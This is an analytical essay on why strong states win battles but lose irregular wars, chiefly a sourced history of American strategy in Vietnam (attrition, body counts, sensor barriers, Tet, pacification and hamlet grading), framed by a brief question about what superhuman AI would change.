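# Battlefield superiority and political victory in irregular wars, and what superhuman AI would change

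## Battlefield superiority, political aims and irregular war

Several times since 1945, a powerful state has won most of the fighting against a much weaker enemy but failed to achieve its war aims. The best-known statement of the problem is an exchange in Hanoi on 25 April 1975. "You know you never defeated us on the battlefield," an American colonel, Harry Summers, told a North Vietnamese colonel named Tu. "That may be so," Tu replied, "but it is also irrelevant." The United States had defended South Vietnam for years and lost tens of thousands of lives. Five days after the exchange, North Vietnamese troops took Saigon, the South's capital.

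The story comes from the American side. Summers opened the introduction to *On Strategy*, a study he wrote for the US Army War College and first published in 1981, with the exchange and gave the details in a footnote. At the time of the exchange, he was chief of the negotiations division in the US delegation to the Four Party Joint Military Team, a body left over from the 1973 peace agreement, and Tu headed the North Vietnamese delegation. Later writers have been vaguer. In *The Enduring Lessons of Vietnam*, Martin Clemis (2025) does not name the American colonel and says the story may be apocryphal. The footnote makes it less likely that the story was invented, but the wording still depends on Summers's recollection.

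Summers largely conceded Tu's point. By his account, the Army moved almost a million soldiers a year in and out of Vietnam at the height of the war and threw the enemy back with terrible losses in engagement after engagement. He wrote the book to find out how such an army could lose. Still, Tu's word "irrelevant" was too strong. Saigon fell to a conventional attack by 17 North Vietnamese divisions, and the war would have ended differently if the South Vietnamese army had won those battles. Only the record of the American army, whose last troops had gone home two years earlier, had become irrelevant by April 1975.

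### Terms

Battlefield superiority is the ability to win most engagements and destroy enemy forces while keeping one's own losses acceptable. The United States had it in Vietnam, according to Summers. A political aim is the lasting state of affairs a government goes to war to bring about. In Vietnam, the American aim was a South Vietnam able to survive as a separate country. The losses a country will accept depend on how badly it wants its political aim, so whether it has battlefield superiority depends partly on politics.

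In an asymmetric war, one side has far greater material power than the other, as the United States had over North Vietnam. In an irregular war, at least one side avoids open battle and competes for the control or support of a population. The Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas of South Vietnam, fought this way, using ambushes, assassinations and a great deal of propaganda. Many wars are both asymmetric and irregular, but some are only one. The 1991 Gulf War was very asymmetric but involved little irregular warfare, as an American-led coalition drove a much weaker Iraqi army out of Kuwait in open battle.

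An insurgency is an organised armed effort to replace a government or expel an occupier, and counterinsurgency is the effort to defeat it. The Taliban, the Islamist movement that American forces drove from power in Afghanistan in 2001, waged an insurgency there until they retook the country in 2021. The stronger side in such a war often consists of an intervener, the outside power that sends forces, and a host government, the local government it fights to protect or install. The United States was the intervener in both Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the host governments were in Saigon and Kabul. The two parties' interests overlap but are not identical, and only the intervener can withdraw to its own country.

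Legitimacy is people's belief that a government has the right to rule, so that they obey without constant force. A farmer who dislikes the government but pays his taxes without a soldier at the door grants it some legitimacy. A sanctuary is a place, often across a border, where insurgents can rest and rearm out of their enemy's reach. North Vietnamese forces used Laos and Cambodia as sanctuaries. Summers called these sanctuaries "a self-inflicted wound" because he thought the neutrality the Americans were respecting there was a myth.

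### War as a means

Most Western strategists still start from an argument by Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought Napoleon's armies. In *On War*, he defined war as violence intended to compel an opponent "to fulfil our will" and described it as "a mere continuation of policy by other means".

Clausewitz argued that, in theory, each side should try to disarm the other completely, because an enemy who still has arms may yet win, and should use every means it has, because the other will do the same. Real wars stop short of this. They take time, states commit their strength a piece at a time, and the beaten side often sees its defeat as a temporary evil that later politics may repair. When states don't make a total effort, Clausewitz thought the political object, meaning whatever the government wanted in the first place, determines how much effort the war is worth. A government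 that wants only a little will make only a small effort and will give up sooner.

In the next chapter, Clausewitz distinguished between the enemy's armed forces, country and will. A war can continue even after the victor destroys the forces and occupies the country, because fighting may break out again from inside the country or with help from allies. His account, written more than a century before the Vietnam War, fairly describes an insurgency with a sanctuary.

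He also explained how the weaker side can win. It chooses the smallest possible aim, which is to resist, and destroys enough of the enemy's strength to make each further year of war a serious loss. If it can keep going, the stronger side's losses will eventually exceed the value it places on its aim, and it will stop fighting. His example was Frederick the Great of Prussia, who was never strong enough to overthrow Austria in the Seven Years' War (1756–1763) but conserved his resources until the powers allied against him made peace. The loss a side will bear before it gives up its aim is its cost tolerance, which is not necessarily higher for the side with more guns.

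A count of battles won measures damage to the enemy's forces, but not the enemy's will, the growing toll on the winner, or who runs a village after the troops leave. American leaders knew this during the Vietnam War. In October 1966 Robert McNamara wrote in his *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that American forces had done "somewhat better militarily" than he had anticipated, which made him a little less pessimistic "in one respect". A year earlier he had seen about even odds that early 1967 would bring a military stand-off, with "pacification", the effort to bring the countryside under the government's control, still stalled.

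In some wars, counting battles won is a good enough measure of success. Clausewitz noted that the political object can itself be the military aim, as when a state wants to conquer a province, and then whoever wins the battles gets the province. Kuwait in 1991 was close to this case. At other times, military action cannot achieve the political object directly, so commanders have to choose a military aim to stand in for it. American commanders in Vietnam could not attack "the insecurity of South Vietnam", so they attacked enemy units. The outcome of a battle could not show whether destroying those units made South Vietnam more secure.

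Some years before Tu's reply, a writer for the U.S. Naval Institute (1970) had made the same point with the same adjective, remarking that victory "often is irrelevant" and that the Germans "specialized in winning battles and losing wars". The remark about the Germans is imprecise, since Germany also lost many battles in those wars. The same writer held that fighting "co-determines the outcome of war, sometimes more and sometimes less", which is probably closer to the truth than Tu's reply.

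### Three wars and their aims

Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan are the main American cases. The table lists the aims that presidents gave the public as the fighting began or widened. Lyndon Johnson stated the aims for Vietnam in *Peace Without Conquest*, a speech of April 1965. George W. Bush stated those for Iraq in *The President's Radio Address* (2003) and those for Afghanistan in the White House's *Presidential Address to the Nation* (2001).

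| War | Main years of US fighting | Stated political aim | Peak US troops | US military deaths | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 1965–1973 | An independent South Vietnam, free from attack | More than 500,000 | 58,220 | North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975 |
| Iraq | 2003–2011 | Disarm Iraq, end its support for terrorism, free its people | 157,800 (yearly average) | About 4,500 | Saddam Hussein's regime fell; insurgency followed, and Iran gained influence |
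| Afghanistan | 2001–2021 | Stop terrorists using the country as a base; attack the Taliban's military capability | About 100,000 | About 2,500 | The Taliban returned to power in 2021 |

The troop figures measure slightly different things. The Vietnam figure is a peak, taken from *Ratio Of Contractors To Troops At War?* (2009), a report by the San Diego broadcaster KPBS. For Afghanistan, the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Contractor and Troop Levels in Iraq and Afghanistan* (2015) lists 99,800 troops in March 2011. The Iraq figure, also from the Congressional Research Service, is an average for the 2008 fiscal year, so the highest monthly figure will have been higher. The Vietnam death count comes from the National Archives' *Vietnam War U.S. Military Fatal Casualty Statistics*, whose earliest record dates from 1956, well before American combat units arrived.

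These three wars were chosen because their results were disappointing, so they cannot show that strong states usually fail. Some strong states have defeated insurgencies. The table is also less certain than it looks, because it would list different aims if it used other dates.

The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 288* (1964) records that in March 1964 Johnson approved a report by McNamara on Vietnam and directed all agencies to carry out its recommendations. *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam* (1964) gives the goal in that year's policy papers as "an independent non-Communist South Vietnam". In a speech a year later, Johnson promised that the South Vietnamese would guide their own country in their own way, and he left out "non-Communist" when he stated the objective. If South Vietnam had freely chosen communism, the outcome would have met the aim Johnson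 stated publicly but not the one in the policy papers.

Summers cites a study by Hugh Arnold, a professor at the University of Nebraska, who found some 22 separate official justifications for American involvement in Indochina from 1949 through 1967, while North Vietnam had one. The original mission of the American command in Saigon was to help defeat communist aggression and to attain an independent South Vietnam in a secure environment. Summers pointed out that only the first half was properly a military task. In August 1969 President Richard Nixon's administration gave the command a new mission of "maximum assistance" to South Vietnamese forces. Summers took the real objective from then on to be withdrawal, which the United States completed in January 1973. The United States therefore achieved its 1969 aim but failed completely to achieve its 1965 aim. In a 1974 survey of Army generals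 who had commanded in Vietnam, almost 70 per cent had been uncertain of the war's objectives.

The aims of the war in Afghanistan drifted in the same way. On 7 October 2001 Bush spoke of disrupting the use of the country as a terrorist base and attacking the Taliban's military capability. American forces had done most of that within months. The George W. Bush Presidential Library now describes the same speech as announcing that military action would "remove the Taliban regime and eliminate al Qaeda in Afghanistan", which is a much broader aim. In the years after the speech, the aim grew again into building an Afghan state that could defend itself. The war failed in 2021 when judged by this last aim.

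Critics often judge the Iraq war by a standard that Bush did not set in his radio address. The Cipher Brief's *Winning Battles, Losing Strategy*, a 2026 opinion piece, calls the invasion a gift to Tehran because it removed the regime that had contained Iran for decades. That is a serious drawback, but it is separate from whether the United States disarmed Iraq (which turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons) or freed the Iraqis.

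Clausewitz expected political aims to change greatly during a war, and perhaps to become totally different by the end, because events keep reshaping them. Anyone judging these wars therefore has to specify the aim and its date. But if a political aim means a *lasting* state of affairs, the later and larger aims deserve more weight than the opening ones. For example, driving the Taliban out of Kabul for good required someone else to govern there.

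### The question superhuman AI raises

Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning, research and persuasion. The systems that helped armies choose targets in Gaza and Iran between 2023 and 2026 were much narrower. But AI now solves research problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, so governments deciding what to build and when to fight have a practical reason to ask what a far more capable system would do for the stronger side in an irregular war.

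How superhuman AI would change irregular wars depends on why strong states have failed in them, which scholars have disputed since the 1970s. Sometimes their armies lacked the capability to reach the enemy or the knowledge to identify it. Other causes may have involved consent, legitimacy, endurance or the choice of aims. One way to sort these causes is to ask whether the intervening state would have achieved its political aim if it had had the weapon or information it lacked.

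It is sometimes easy to tell whether an obstacle is a lack of knowledge or a political choice. A patrol that cannot tell a guerrilla from a farmer lacks knowledge, and a machine that could tell them apart would supply it. The sanctuaries in Laos are harder to classify. In April 1967 General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, asked for more troops and hoped for permission to drive into Laos. Summers reports that the plan failed because President Johnson was unwilling to mobilise the reserves, which would have caused trouble at home. This appears to have been a political choice by a president who had a military option. Yet in 1977 General Bruce Palmer, who had commanded the US Army's forces in Vietnam, argued that a defensive line across Laos to the Thai border would have needed no reserves, and four fewer divisions than the United States actually sent. If Palmer was right,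 a better planner in 1967 could have removed the political obstacle by finding a plan that needed fewer troops, and some of what looks like a political constraint was the result of poor planning.

Legitimacy looks harder to address. Summers thought that only the South Vietnamese could accomplish "nation building" in South Vietnam, and on that view more American skill, human or artificial, would not have helped. Endurance falls somewhere in between. Johnson promised in 1965 that "We will not grow tired," but within eight years the country was tired enough of the war to leave. If a country will tolerate a fixed amount of loss, then a technology that greatly reduced American deaths would have let the United States fight for more years, though it is less clear what the South Vietnamese government would have done with that time.

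## Vietnam, 1965 to 1968: a war of attrition

When President Johnson sent combat troops to South Vietnam in 1965, American leaders expected the communists to tire of the war first. They had ruled out invading North Vietnam, which might have brought in China, so they could not end the war by taking Hanoi. They settled on attrition, trying to win by killing enemy fighters faster than the enemy could replace them. Mueller (1980), in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, argued that this strategy depended on the single assumption that North Vietnam would give up at some level of punishment.

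### The crossover point

Westmoreland ran the war from the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon. His plan began with "search and destroy" operations, in which large American units searched for communist troops and attacked them with artillery and aircraft. He expected communist losses to rise until they exceeded the number of men arriving from the North or joining up in the South, which he called the "crossover point". After that, communist forces would shrink, and Hanoi would eventually see that it could not win and would stop fighting.

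The strategy relied on arithmetic up to the crossover point, and after that on a guess about what leaders in Hanoi would do. The guess had precedents. Mueller noted that communist guerrillas in Greece, the Philippines and Malaya had faded away, and that the communist side in Korea had accepted a return to roughly the old boundary. In 1967 Westmoreland said the United States would "go on bleeding them" until Hanoi had to reassess its position.

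The war had no front line whose movement could show who was winning. MACV had some data on village control, but in these years it relied mainly on the body count, the number of enemy dead that troops reported finding after a fight. According to Moïse's *The War in Numbers*, the headquarters estimated total enemy losses by adding 28 men (35 by 1967) for every 100 bodies, to account for those it assumed had later died of wounds or been permanently disabled.

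Officers who reported low body counts hurt their chances of promotion, so many exaggerated. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled superiors telling him to make up a number. In a 1974 survey of Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, 61 per cent said the count was often inflated and 26 per cent called it accurate within reason. Two groups of analysts checked the 1966 count against the same 70 captured documents. According to Mueller, one group confirmed it to within 1.8 per cent, while the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office concluded that it was at least 30 per cent too high.

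Estimates of total communist losses may have been roughly right even though body counts were inflated. Moïse argues that bombing, artillery and disease killed many communist soldiers whose bodies no American saw, and that these deaths roughly cancelled out the false claims. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, records another defence that officials made in 1967. They accepted that the figures were too high but thought the bias was consistent enough for the trend to be informative. That is reasonable for judging whether losses were rising. But finding the crossover point required comparing actual losses with actual replacements, so a 30 per cent error mattered a great deal.

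Contemporary figures suggest that the crossover point was far off. HistoryNet's *In the war's biggest operation, Westmoreland won his 'big unit' campaign* puts communist battle deaths in 1966 at about 5,000 a month, or 60,000 a year. Soldier of Fortune's *The U.S. Army in Vietnam* gives MACV's estimate for 1967 as 81,000. Adding 35 men for every 100 dead gives about 109,000 permanent losses. If the true number of deaths was 30 per cent lower, permanent losses were about 77,000.

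North Vietnam's 1960 census counted 15.9 million people. In a young population, very roughly one person in a hundred is a male who turns 18 in a given year, which suggests that about 150,000 men reached military age each year. Some were unfit and others had to grow food, but the figure leaves out everyone the communists recruited in the South. Even MACV's own estimate of enemy losses was lower than the probable number of young men coming of age in the North. American troops might have killed more men than Hanoi chose to send in a given year, but they were not close to exhausting the supply of recruits.

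MACV's estimates of enemy strength also showed that the force was not shrinking. Moïse reports that MACV listed about 96,500 regular and support troops in January 1966. By September 1967 the figure was about 144,000, after subtracting guerrillas, militia and political staff from the published total, though some of the increase came from the late discovery of existing units. McNamara had already told Johnson in an October 1966 memorandum, reprinted in *Key Texts from Pentagon's Vietnam Study*, that the enemy could "more than replace" his losses. In November 1964, before the American build-up, Maxwell Taylor, the ambassador in Saigon, cabled that he could not explain the Viet Cong's continued strength if reports of their losses were even roughly correct. Time quoted him as saying that they had "the recuperative powers of the phoenix".

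Political pressure also affected estimates of enemy strength. In May 1967 MACV's intelligence chief, Major General Joseph McChristian, was ready to sharply raise the estimates for guerrillas, militia and political staff. Westmoreland blocked the change because he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react. Over the summer, even the lowest figures analysts could argue for were heading towards a total well above 400,000, while reporters had been given 297,000. In October MACV dropped the militia and political staff from its total, which fell to 235,852.

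### Who started the fighting

The Systems Analysis office found a more basic problem with attrition. It sent commanders and officials a monthly report on the war, and Thayer (1975) later collected every article in *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972*. For a May 1967 paper, the analysts took detailed accounts of 56 firefights from 1966, each involving at least a platoon, and sorted the fights by how they began.

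In 37 of the 56 fights, the communists attacked first. They hit American troops landing by helicopter, assaulted a defended perimeter, or ambushed or surrounded a unit on the move. In seven more, the Americans advanced and ran into hidden positions they had not known about. The communists therefore had the initiative or the advantage of surprise in 44 fights, or 79 per cent. American commanders attacked a fortified position with reasonably accurate knowledge of the enemy in only three, and they ambushed a moving enemy unit in five. An Army study of other battles found that the enemy started 88 per cent of them.

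The 56 fights are a small sample and were not chosen at random. The analysts also reviewed official reports on 77 American operations. They could classify only about a third of the enemy casualties, and 62 per cent of those came in fights the enemy had sought. The exact percentage is uncertain, but all three sets of evidence indicate that the communists started most of the fighting.

This gave Hanoi considerable control over its own losses. The communists usually lost heavily when they attacked, so the body count stayed high while they kept attacking. If losses became too great, they could withdraw into the jungle, disperse among the population or switch to mortar attacks and small raids. Their losses would then fall below the number of replacements, and they could rebuild before attacking again. The Americans could therefore win almost every battle without reaching the crossover point.

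In September 1968 the analysts tested this idea with figures on operations and deaths. Deaths on either side hardly changed when American and South Vietnamese forces mounted more operations, but rose on both sides when the communists attacked more often. The rate of communist attacks accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation. In July 1968 communist deaths fell sharply despite a very high level of allied operations. The analysts called the statistics tentative, and a correlation cannot show how many people would have died under a different strategy, but this one does suggest that more searching would not have killed many more of the enemy. The analysts also judged that the communists had enough manpower to sustain the very high losses of early 1968 for at least three more years. They concluded that any strategy of attrition was "untenable" if the enemy kept the initiative.

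American losses were rising too. By Moïse's figures, enemy action killed 5,008 Americans in 1966 and 9,377 in 1967. In *Actions Recommended for Vietnam*, McNamara (1966) thought the enemy had adopted "a strategy of keeping us busy and waiting us out".

### The breaking point

Much of the American problem was a lack of information. If American units could have found communist troops who were trying to hide, Hanoi would have lost much of its control over how fast they died. But the Americans would still have needed to know how many deaths North Vietnam would accept.

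Mueller tried to measure this by comparing the Vietnamese communists with the losers and winners of other wars. He thought the official total of 950,765 communist military deaths from 1965 to 1974 was too high and estimated 500,000 to 600,000. Part of his evidence was a 1969 interview in which General Vo Nguyen Giap, the North Vietnamese commander, agreed that he had lost half a million men. Mueller's estimate was 2.5 to 3 per cent of a population of 20 million, which included the North and the part of the South that he took to be on its side. He found that very few of the hundreds of participants in 100 international wars since 1816, catalogued by the political scientists J. David Singer and Melvin Small, had lost even 2 per cent.

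| Country or side | War | Battle deaths as a share of prewar population |
|---|---|---|
| Paraguay | Chaco War, 1932–1935 | 5.6% |
| Romania | First World War | 4.7% |
| Germany | Second World War | 4.4% |
| Soviet Union | Second World War | 4.4% |
| France | First World War | 3.3% |
| Bolivia | Chaco War, 1932–1935 | 3.2% |
| Vietnamese communists | Vietnam War | 2.5–3% |
| Germany | First World War | 2.7% |
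| Japan | Second World War | 1.4% |
| China and North Korea together | Korean War | Under 0.2% |

The communist share would be between 3.1 and 3.8 per cent of the North's population alone, or between 1.7 and 2 per cent of the population of both Vietnams. Even the lowest of these figures is higher than Japan's. The comparison with Korea is weaker because China's huge population makes the combined share tiny. Mueller acknowledged that North Korea alone may have lost 6 per cent, but he pointed out that it had been beaten long before its losses got that high and was saved only by Chinese intervention.

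He concluded that American planners had made a reasonable mistake. Most countries in North Vietnam's position would have stopped earlier, particularly since it could have given up the war in the South and survived as a state. He suggested that its breaking point might have been only slightly higher, at 4 or 5 per cent, or close to extermination. Konrad Kellen studied interviews with communist prisoners for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military. He found that the prisoners believed in their cause and were certain of winning. Prisoners are not typical soldiers, but one would expect them to be more discouraged than the rest.

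Richard Betts of the Brookings Institution, in a reply published with Mueller's article, thought Mueller had understated Hanoi's stake in the war. North Vietnam saw the South as part of its own country, so unification may have been a goal it would not give up to stop its losses. The United States was defending a distant ally in a region that mattered much less to it than Europe. Several later theories of why strong states lose start from this difference in willingness to accept losses. The difference also means that even an accurate body count could not have shown how close Hanoi was to giving up.

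### Bombing and the sensor barrier

American leaders also tried to make the war more damaging to North Vietnam by attacking the country and its supply lines from the air. Operation Rolling Thunder, the bombing of the North, began in March 1965 and ended in late 1968. The White House chose targets one by one and seldom approved major ones around Hanoi and the port of Haiphong, because it feared a wider war with China or the Soviet Union. Even so, by Moïse's figures, American aircraft dropped about 643,000 tons of munitions on the North during the campaign. The Air Force alone lost 541 aircraft in it, according to *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official Air Force history.

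In August 1966 JASON, a group of university scientists who advised the Pentagon, told McNamara that the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) attributes the poor results to restrictions on targets. General William Momyer, commander of the Seventh Air Force in Vietnam from 1966 to 1968, thought that closing the ports and cutting the railway to China might have changed Hanoi's will to fight. The United States did mine the ports in 1972, but Mueller cites American military experts who expected supplies to get through by rail after some adjustments. The bombing of 1965 to 1968 shows that a very large restricted campaign did not work, but it cannot settle whether an unrestricted one would have.

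The JASON scientists proposed a barrier of mines and sensors instead. McNamara wanted a line of strongpoints just south of the border between North and South Vietnam, and a zone of sensors across the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths through Laos that carried men and supplies south. The strongpoint line was never finished. The sensor system, Igloo White, operated from late 1967 until the end of 1972.

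Aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors along the trail, usually in strings of five or six. Some hung from trees and picked up the sound of engines and voices, while others stuck in the ground and detected vibrations. Their radio signals were weak, so aircraft circled day and night to relay them to a centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. Two IBM computers there, the most powerful available, matched each signal to a map of the trail. Analysts used the order in which the sensors in a string went off to work out a convoy's speed and direction and predict where it would be when strike aircraft arrived, sometimes within five minutes. The sensors could not locate individual trucks, so pilots used weapons that covered a wide area.

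Nalty puts the cost of the surveillance equipment at $1.68 billion, laser-guided bombs and aircraft modifications at another $450 million, and running the system at about $200 million a year. Elsewhere in the book, he writes that running it cost at least as much as the $2 billion spent setting it up, which is hard to reconcile with the yearly figure.

The results are even harder to establish. The Seventh Air Force claimed about 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in the one after. Yet Nalty reports that North Vietnam imported fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 through 1970. Some trucks may have been damaged and repaired several times, which would explain part of the gap. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 per cent. The claimed totals were probably much too high, although the Air Force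 historian Eduard Mark later found a rough match between the claims and truck imports.

The North Vietnamese drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in trees to fool the sensors. A more serious weakness was that the sensors could monitor only the roads the Americans already knew about. The trail may eventually have included 12,000 miles of roads and paths, and in 1972 North Vietnamese tanks travelled down it undetected and appeared in the South.

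Destroying more trucks might still not have been enough. Thayer, whom Nalty quotes, estimated that only about a twentieth of North Vietnam's imports started down the trail, and that over two-thirds of this reached the battlefield. Communist forces in the South needed few supplies when they avoided combat. Nalty concluded that attacks on supplies could not succeed unless ground fighting forced the enemy to use them up quickly. Controlling the pace of the fighting therefore protected Hanoi against sensor-guided air attacks as well as infantry.

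### The nuclear option

Some officials considered using much greater firepower. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official propose in the spring of 1966 to "toss in a nuke from time to time" so that the enemy could never be sure what was coming. Dyson and three other JASON scientists were appalled and decided to work out what nuclear weapons would do. Weinberg, one of the four, later recalled that they did the work in the summer of 1966. Their report is dated March 1967.

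In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967) considered only strikes on military targets in the war zone. Bridges, airfields and missile sites were good targets. Troops moving in small groups under forest cover were poor ones, because the limit was the ability to find them rather than firepower. In one Army exercise, a reconnaissance plane flew eight sorties over targets that included an infantry company and a tank company and detected none of them. In war games, each nuclear strike had caused about 100 enemy casualties, but the scientists thought the games were misleading because they packed large forces into a few days of intense battle. They thought a longer game would have ended in stalemate, with the enemy retreating into the forest.

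They also considered blocking the trails by blowing down trees. Several hundred weapons of 100 kilotons each could do this over long distances, but they estimated, very roughly, that 50,000 men could reopen a substantial fraction of the trails in a month or two. Further strikes would achieve much less, since "a tree can only be blown down once". Replacing Rolling Thunder with a nuclear version would have taken about 3,000 weapons a year.

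American forces, by contrast, were very good nuclear targets because they were concentrated in 14 bases. About 100 weapons of 10 kilotons would have essentially destroyed the American ability to fight in Vietnam, if the Soviet Union or China had supplied them and the guerrillas had been able to get them close enough. The scientists expected the political effects of using nuclear weapons first to be "uniformly bad", in a passage reproduced in Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*.

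The four men had spent only three man-months on the study and called most of their conclusions tentative. Their dislike of the idea may also have affected their judgement. But their central argument is hard to fault, because a larger explosion does little to help an army that does not know where its enemy is. They deliberately left the destruction of North Vietnam's civilian economy out of the study. The United States could have destroyed the country, but Betts thought this would have been barbaric, extremely dangerous and pointless.

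### The Tet offensive

At the end of January 1968, during Tet, the lunar new year, communist forces attacked cities and towns across South Vietnam. They hoped the Saigon government would collapse and the population would rise up, but neither happened. American and South Vietnamese troops drove the attackers back, and Mueller cites an estimate of 30,000 communist dead. The southern Viet Cong suffered so badly that North Vietnamese regulars did most of the large-scale fighting from then on.

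If attrition had been working as Westmoreland described, this should have brought the war closer to an end. Instead, the fighting continued at a very high level until late June. American combat deaths averaged 403 a week for 21 weeks, and by Moïse's monthly figures more Americans died in action in the first half of 1968 than in all of 1967. MACV had also badly underestimated the enemy force. On 31 January it listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South, but by July it had revised that figure to 93,501.

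In late February General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked Johnson for roughly 226,000 more troops by December, on top of the 506,000 already in Vietnam. Sending them would have required mobilising large numbers of reservists. Johnson called up only 24,500 reservists, and the force grew to 537,000. In the spring he restricted the bombing of the North and announced that he would not run for re-election. Later in the year he stopped the bombing entirely. General Creighton Abrams, who replaced Westmoreland, shifted the emphasis from search and destroy to protecting the population.

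Historians and soldiers still disagree about why a military defeat for the communists had this effect. One explanation is press coverage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The In-Country War* calls Tet a colossal military failure for the communists and says that graphic news reports amplified its effect on American opinion. On this view, Americans saw fighting in the streets of Saigon and did not understand that their side was winning.

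The other explanation is that the government had promised too much. In November 1967 Westmoreland told the National Press Club in Washington that the enemy had not won a major battle in more than a year and that the Viet Cong could no longer fill their ranks from the South. In its year-end assessment, quoted in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 c*, MACV saw reason for "optimism for increased successes in 1968". The offensive began a few weeks later. Moïse thinks warnings of an attack might have been taken more seriously if MACV had admitted in January how fast communist forces were growing.

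The official claims probably explain more than the press coverage does. Dramatic reports must have added to the shock, but a poll in September 1967, four months before the offensive, had already found more Americans against the war than for it. Different reporting would not have reduced the death toll in the following months either. Johnson also had more than television to go on when he considered Wheeler's request for another 200,000 American troops. According to Betts, American intelligence estimates after Tet suggested that the communists could replace even their losses in the offensive by lying low and prolonging the war. The additional troops would then have had to search for them.

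## Vietnam, 1967 to 1975: control of the villages and the fall of Saigon

American officials had started looking for an alternative to the body count before the Tet offensive discredited it. Most South Vietnamese lived in the countryside, in more than 11,000 hamlets, which were clusters of houses grouped into villages. The Viet Cong taxed these people, recruited from them and relied on them for food and information. If the Saigon government controlled the hamlets, the guerrillas would lose all of this, no matter how many of them American troops killed.

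### CORDS and Phoenix

In May 1967 the United States merged most of its civilian and military programmes in the countryside into Civil Operations and Revolutionary Development Support (CORDS). Robert Komer, who came from the White House staff, ran it as a deputy to General Westmoreland, so diplomats and aid workers answered to a general. CORDS advisers worked beside South Vietnamese officials in every province. They helped arm local militias, build schools and clinics, and persuade Viet Cong to defect.

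American firepower often undid this work. The historian Gregory Daddis, whom Belcher quotes in *Sensing, Territory, Population*, wrote that search-and-destroy missions and bombing had left roughly three million South Vietnamese homeless by 1967. CORDS was trying to win people over to a government whose main ally had driven many of them from their homes. The balance shifted after Tet, when Abrams began to emphasize protecting the population.

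The Phoenix programme, which CORDS supervised, targeted the tax collectors, recruiters and organisers who ran the Viet Cong's shadow government in the villages. American and South Vietnamese intelligence agencies pooled their files and drew up lists of names. Police, militia and special units then tried to capture the people on the lists, get them to defect, or kill them. According to official figures, about 81,700 people were "neutralised" from 1968 to 1972, of whom about 26,400 died. Belcher calls Phoenix an assassination programme, while its managers said that most of the dead had fallen in ordinary military operations. Phoenix was meant to be far more precise than bombing, but its precision depended on the accuracy of the lists, and monthly quotas encouraged officials to arrest people on thin evidence.

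### Grading the hamlets

In October 1966 McNamara asked the CIA for a computerised way to measure progress in the countryside. A team of three designed the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) in two weeks to meet his deadline of 1 January 1967. Each month, the American adviser in each district graded every hamlet from E (worst) to A (best) on each of 18 indicators of security and development. On economic programmes, for example, E meant that none had started, C that basic ones were under way and people were interested, and A that most were well advanced in response to popular demand. The hamlet's overall grade was the average of the 18, so a new clinic could offset an ambush in the result. Few advisers spoke Vietnamese, and they got much of their information from South Vietnamese officials.

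A revised version, which the Americans tested in 1969 and used from 1970, took the grading away from the advisers. They now answered 169 questions about each hamlet, and a computer worked out the grade using probabilities that the advisers were not allowed to see. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed the method:

1. The computer started by treating all five grades as equally likely.
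2. For each answer, it looked up how often a hamlet of each grade would give that answer, and updated the probabilities using Bayes' rule.
3. It counted an A as 5 points and an E as 1, calculated the expected score, and rounded it to the nearest whole number.
4. It did this for 19 separate topics, then combined the rounded scores two or three at a time into one final grade.

To take an invented example, suppose an adviser reported no attacks, and the tables gave this answer a probability of 90 per cent in an A hamlet, 70 per cent in a B, 50 in a C, 30 in a D and 10 in an E. If the five grades were equally likely beforehand, the hamlet now has a 36 per cent chance of being an A, 28 of being a B, 20 a C, 12 a D and 4 an E. On a scale from 5 for an A to 1 for an E, its expected score is 3.8, which rounds to 4, a B.

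The real probabilities came from a survey of officers, whose answers varied widely. The designers threw out the extreme answers and averaged the rest, so the grades looked more exact than they were.

Critics have long accused advisers of inflating the grades. Belcher notes that superiors pressed them to show improvement in their districts. David Donovan, who served in Vietnam and watched advisers collect the data, wrote in a memoir that they raised scores over time to feign progress. Dell and Querubin doubt that his experience was typical, because scores in their data tended to get worse between 1970 and 1972. The decline does not rule out inflation in the earlier version of the system, in which advisers chose the grades themselves.

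### Simulmatics asks the villagers

The Army hired an outside firm, the Simulmatics Corporation, to check the first version. Simulmatics had become known for its computer model of American voters for John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign, and it later won Pentagon contracts to study opinion in Vietnam. One of its founders, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, directed the HES project. In the second half of 1967, teams of Saigon University students interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. Analysts turned the answers into grades on the HES scale, and *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) compared these with the advisers' grades.

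The table gives the correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that two sets of grades rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

| Compared with advisers' grades | All topics | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 0.07 | – | – |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Simulmatics analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was "basically sound" for following trends across districts and the country, and that advisers were not deliberately inflating their ratings. But they also found the advisers more optimistic overall than any of the other sources, mainly about development.

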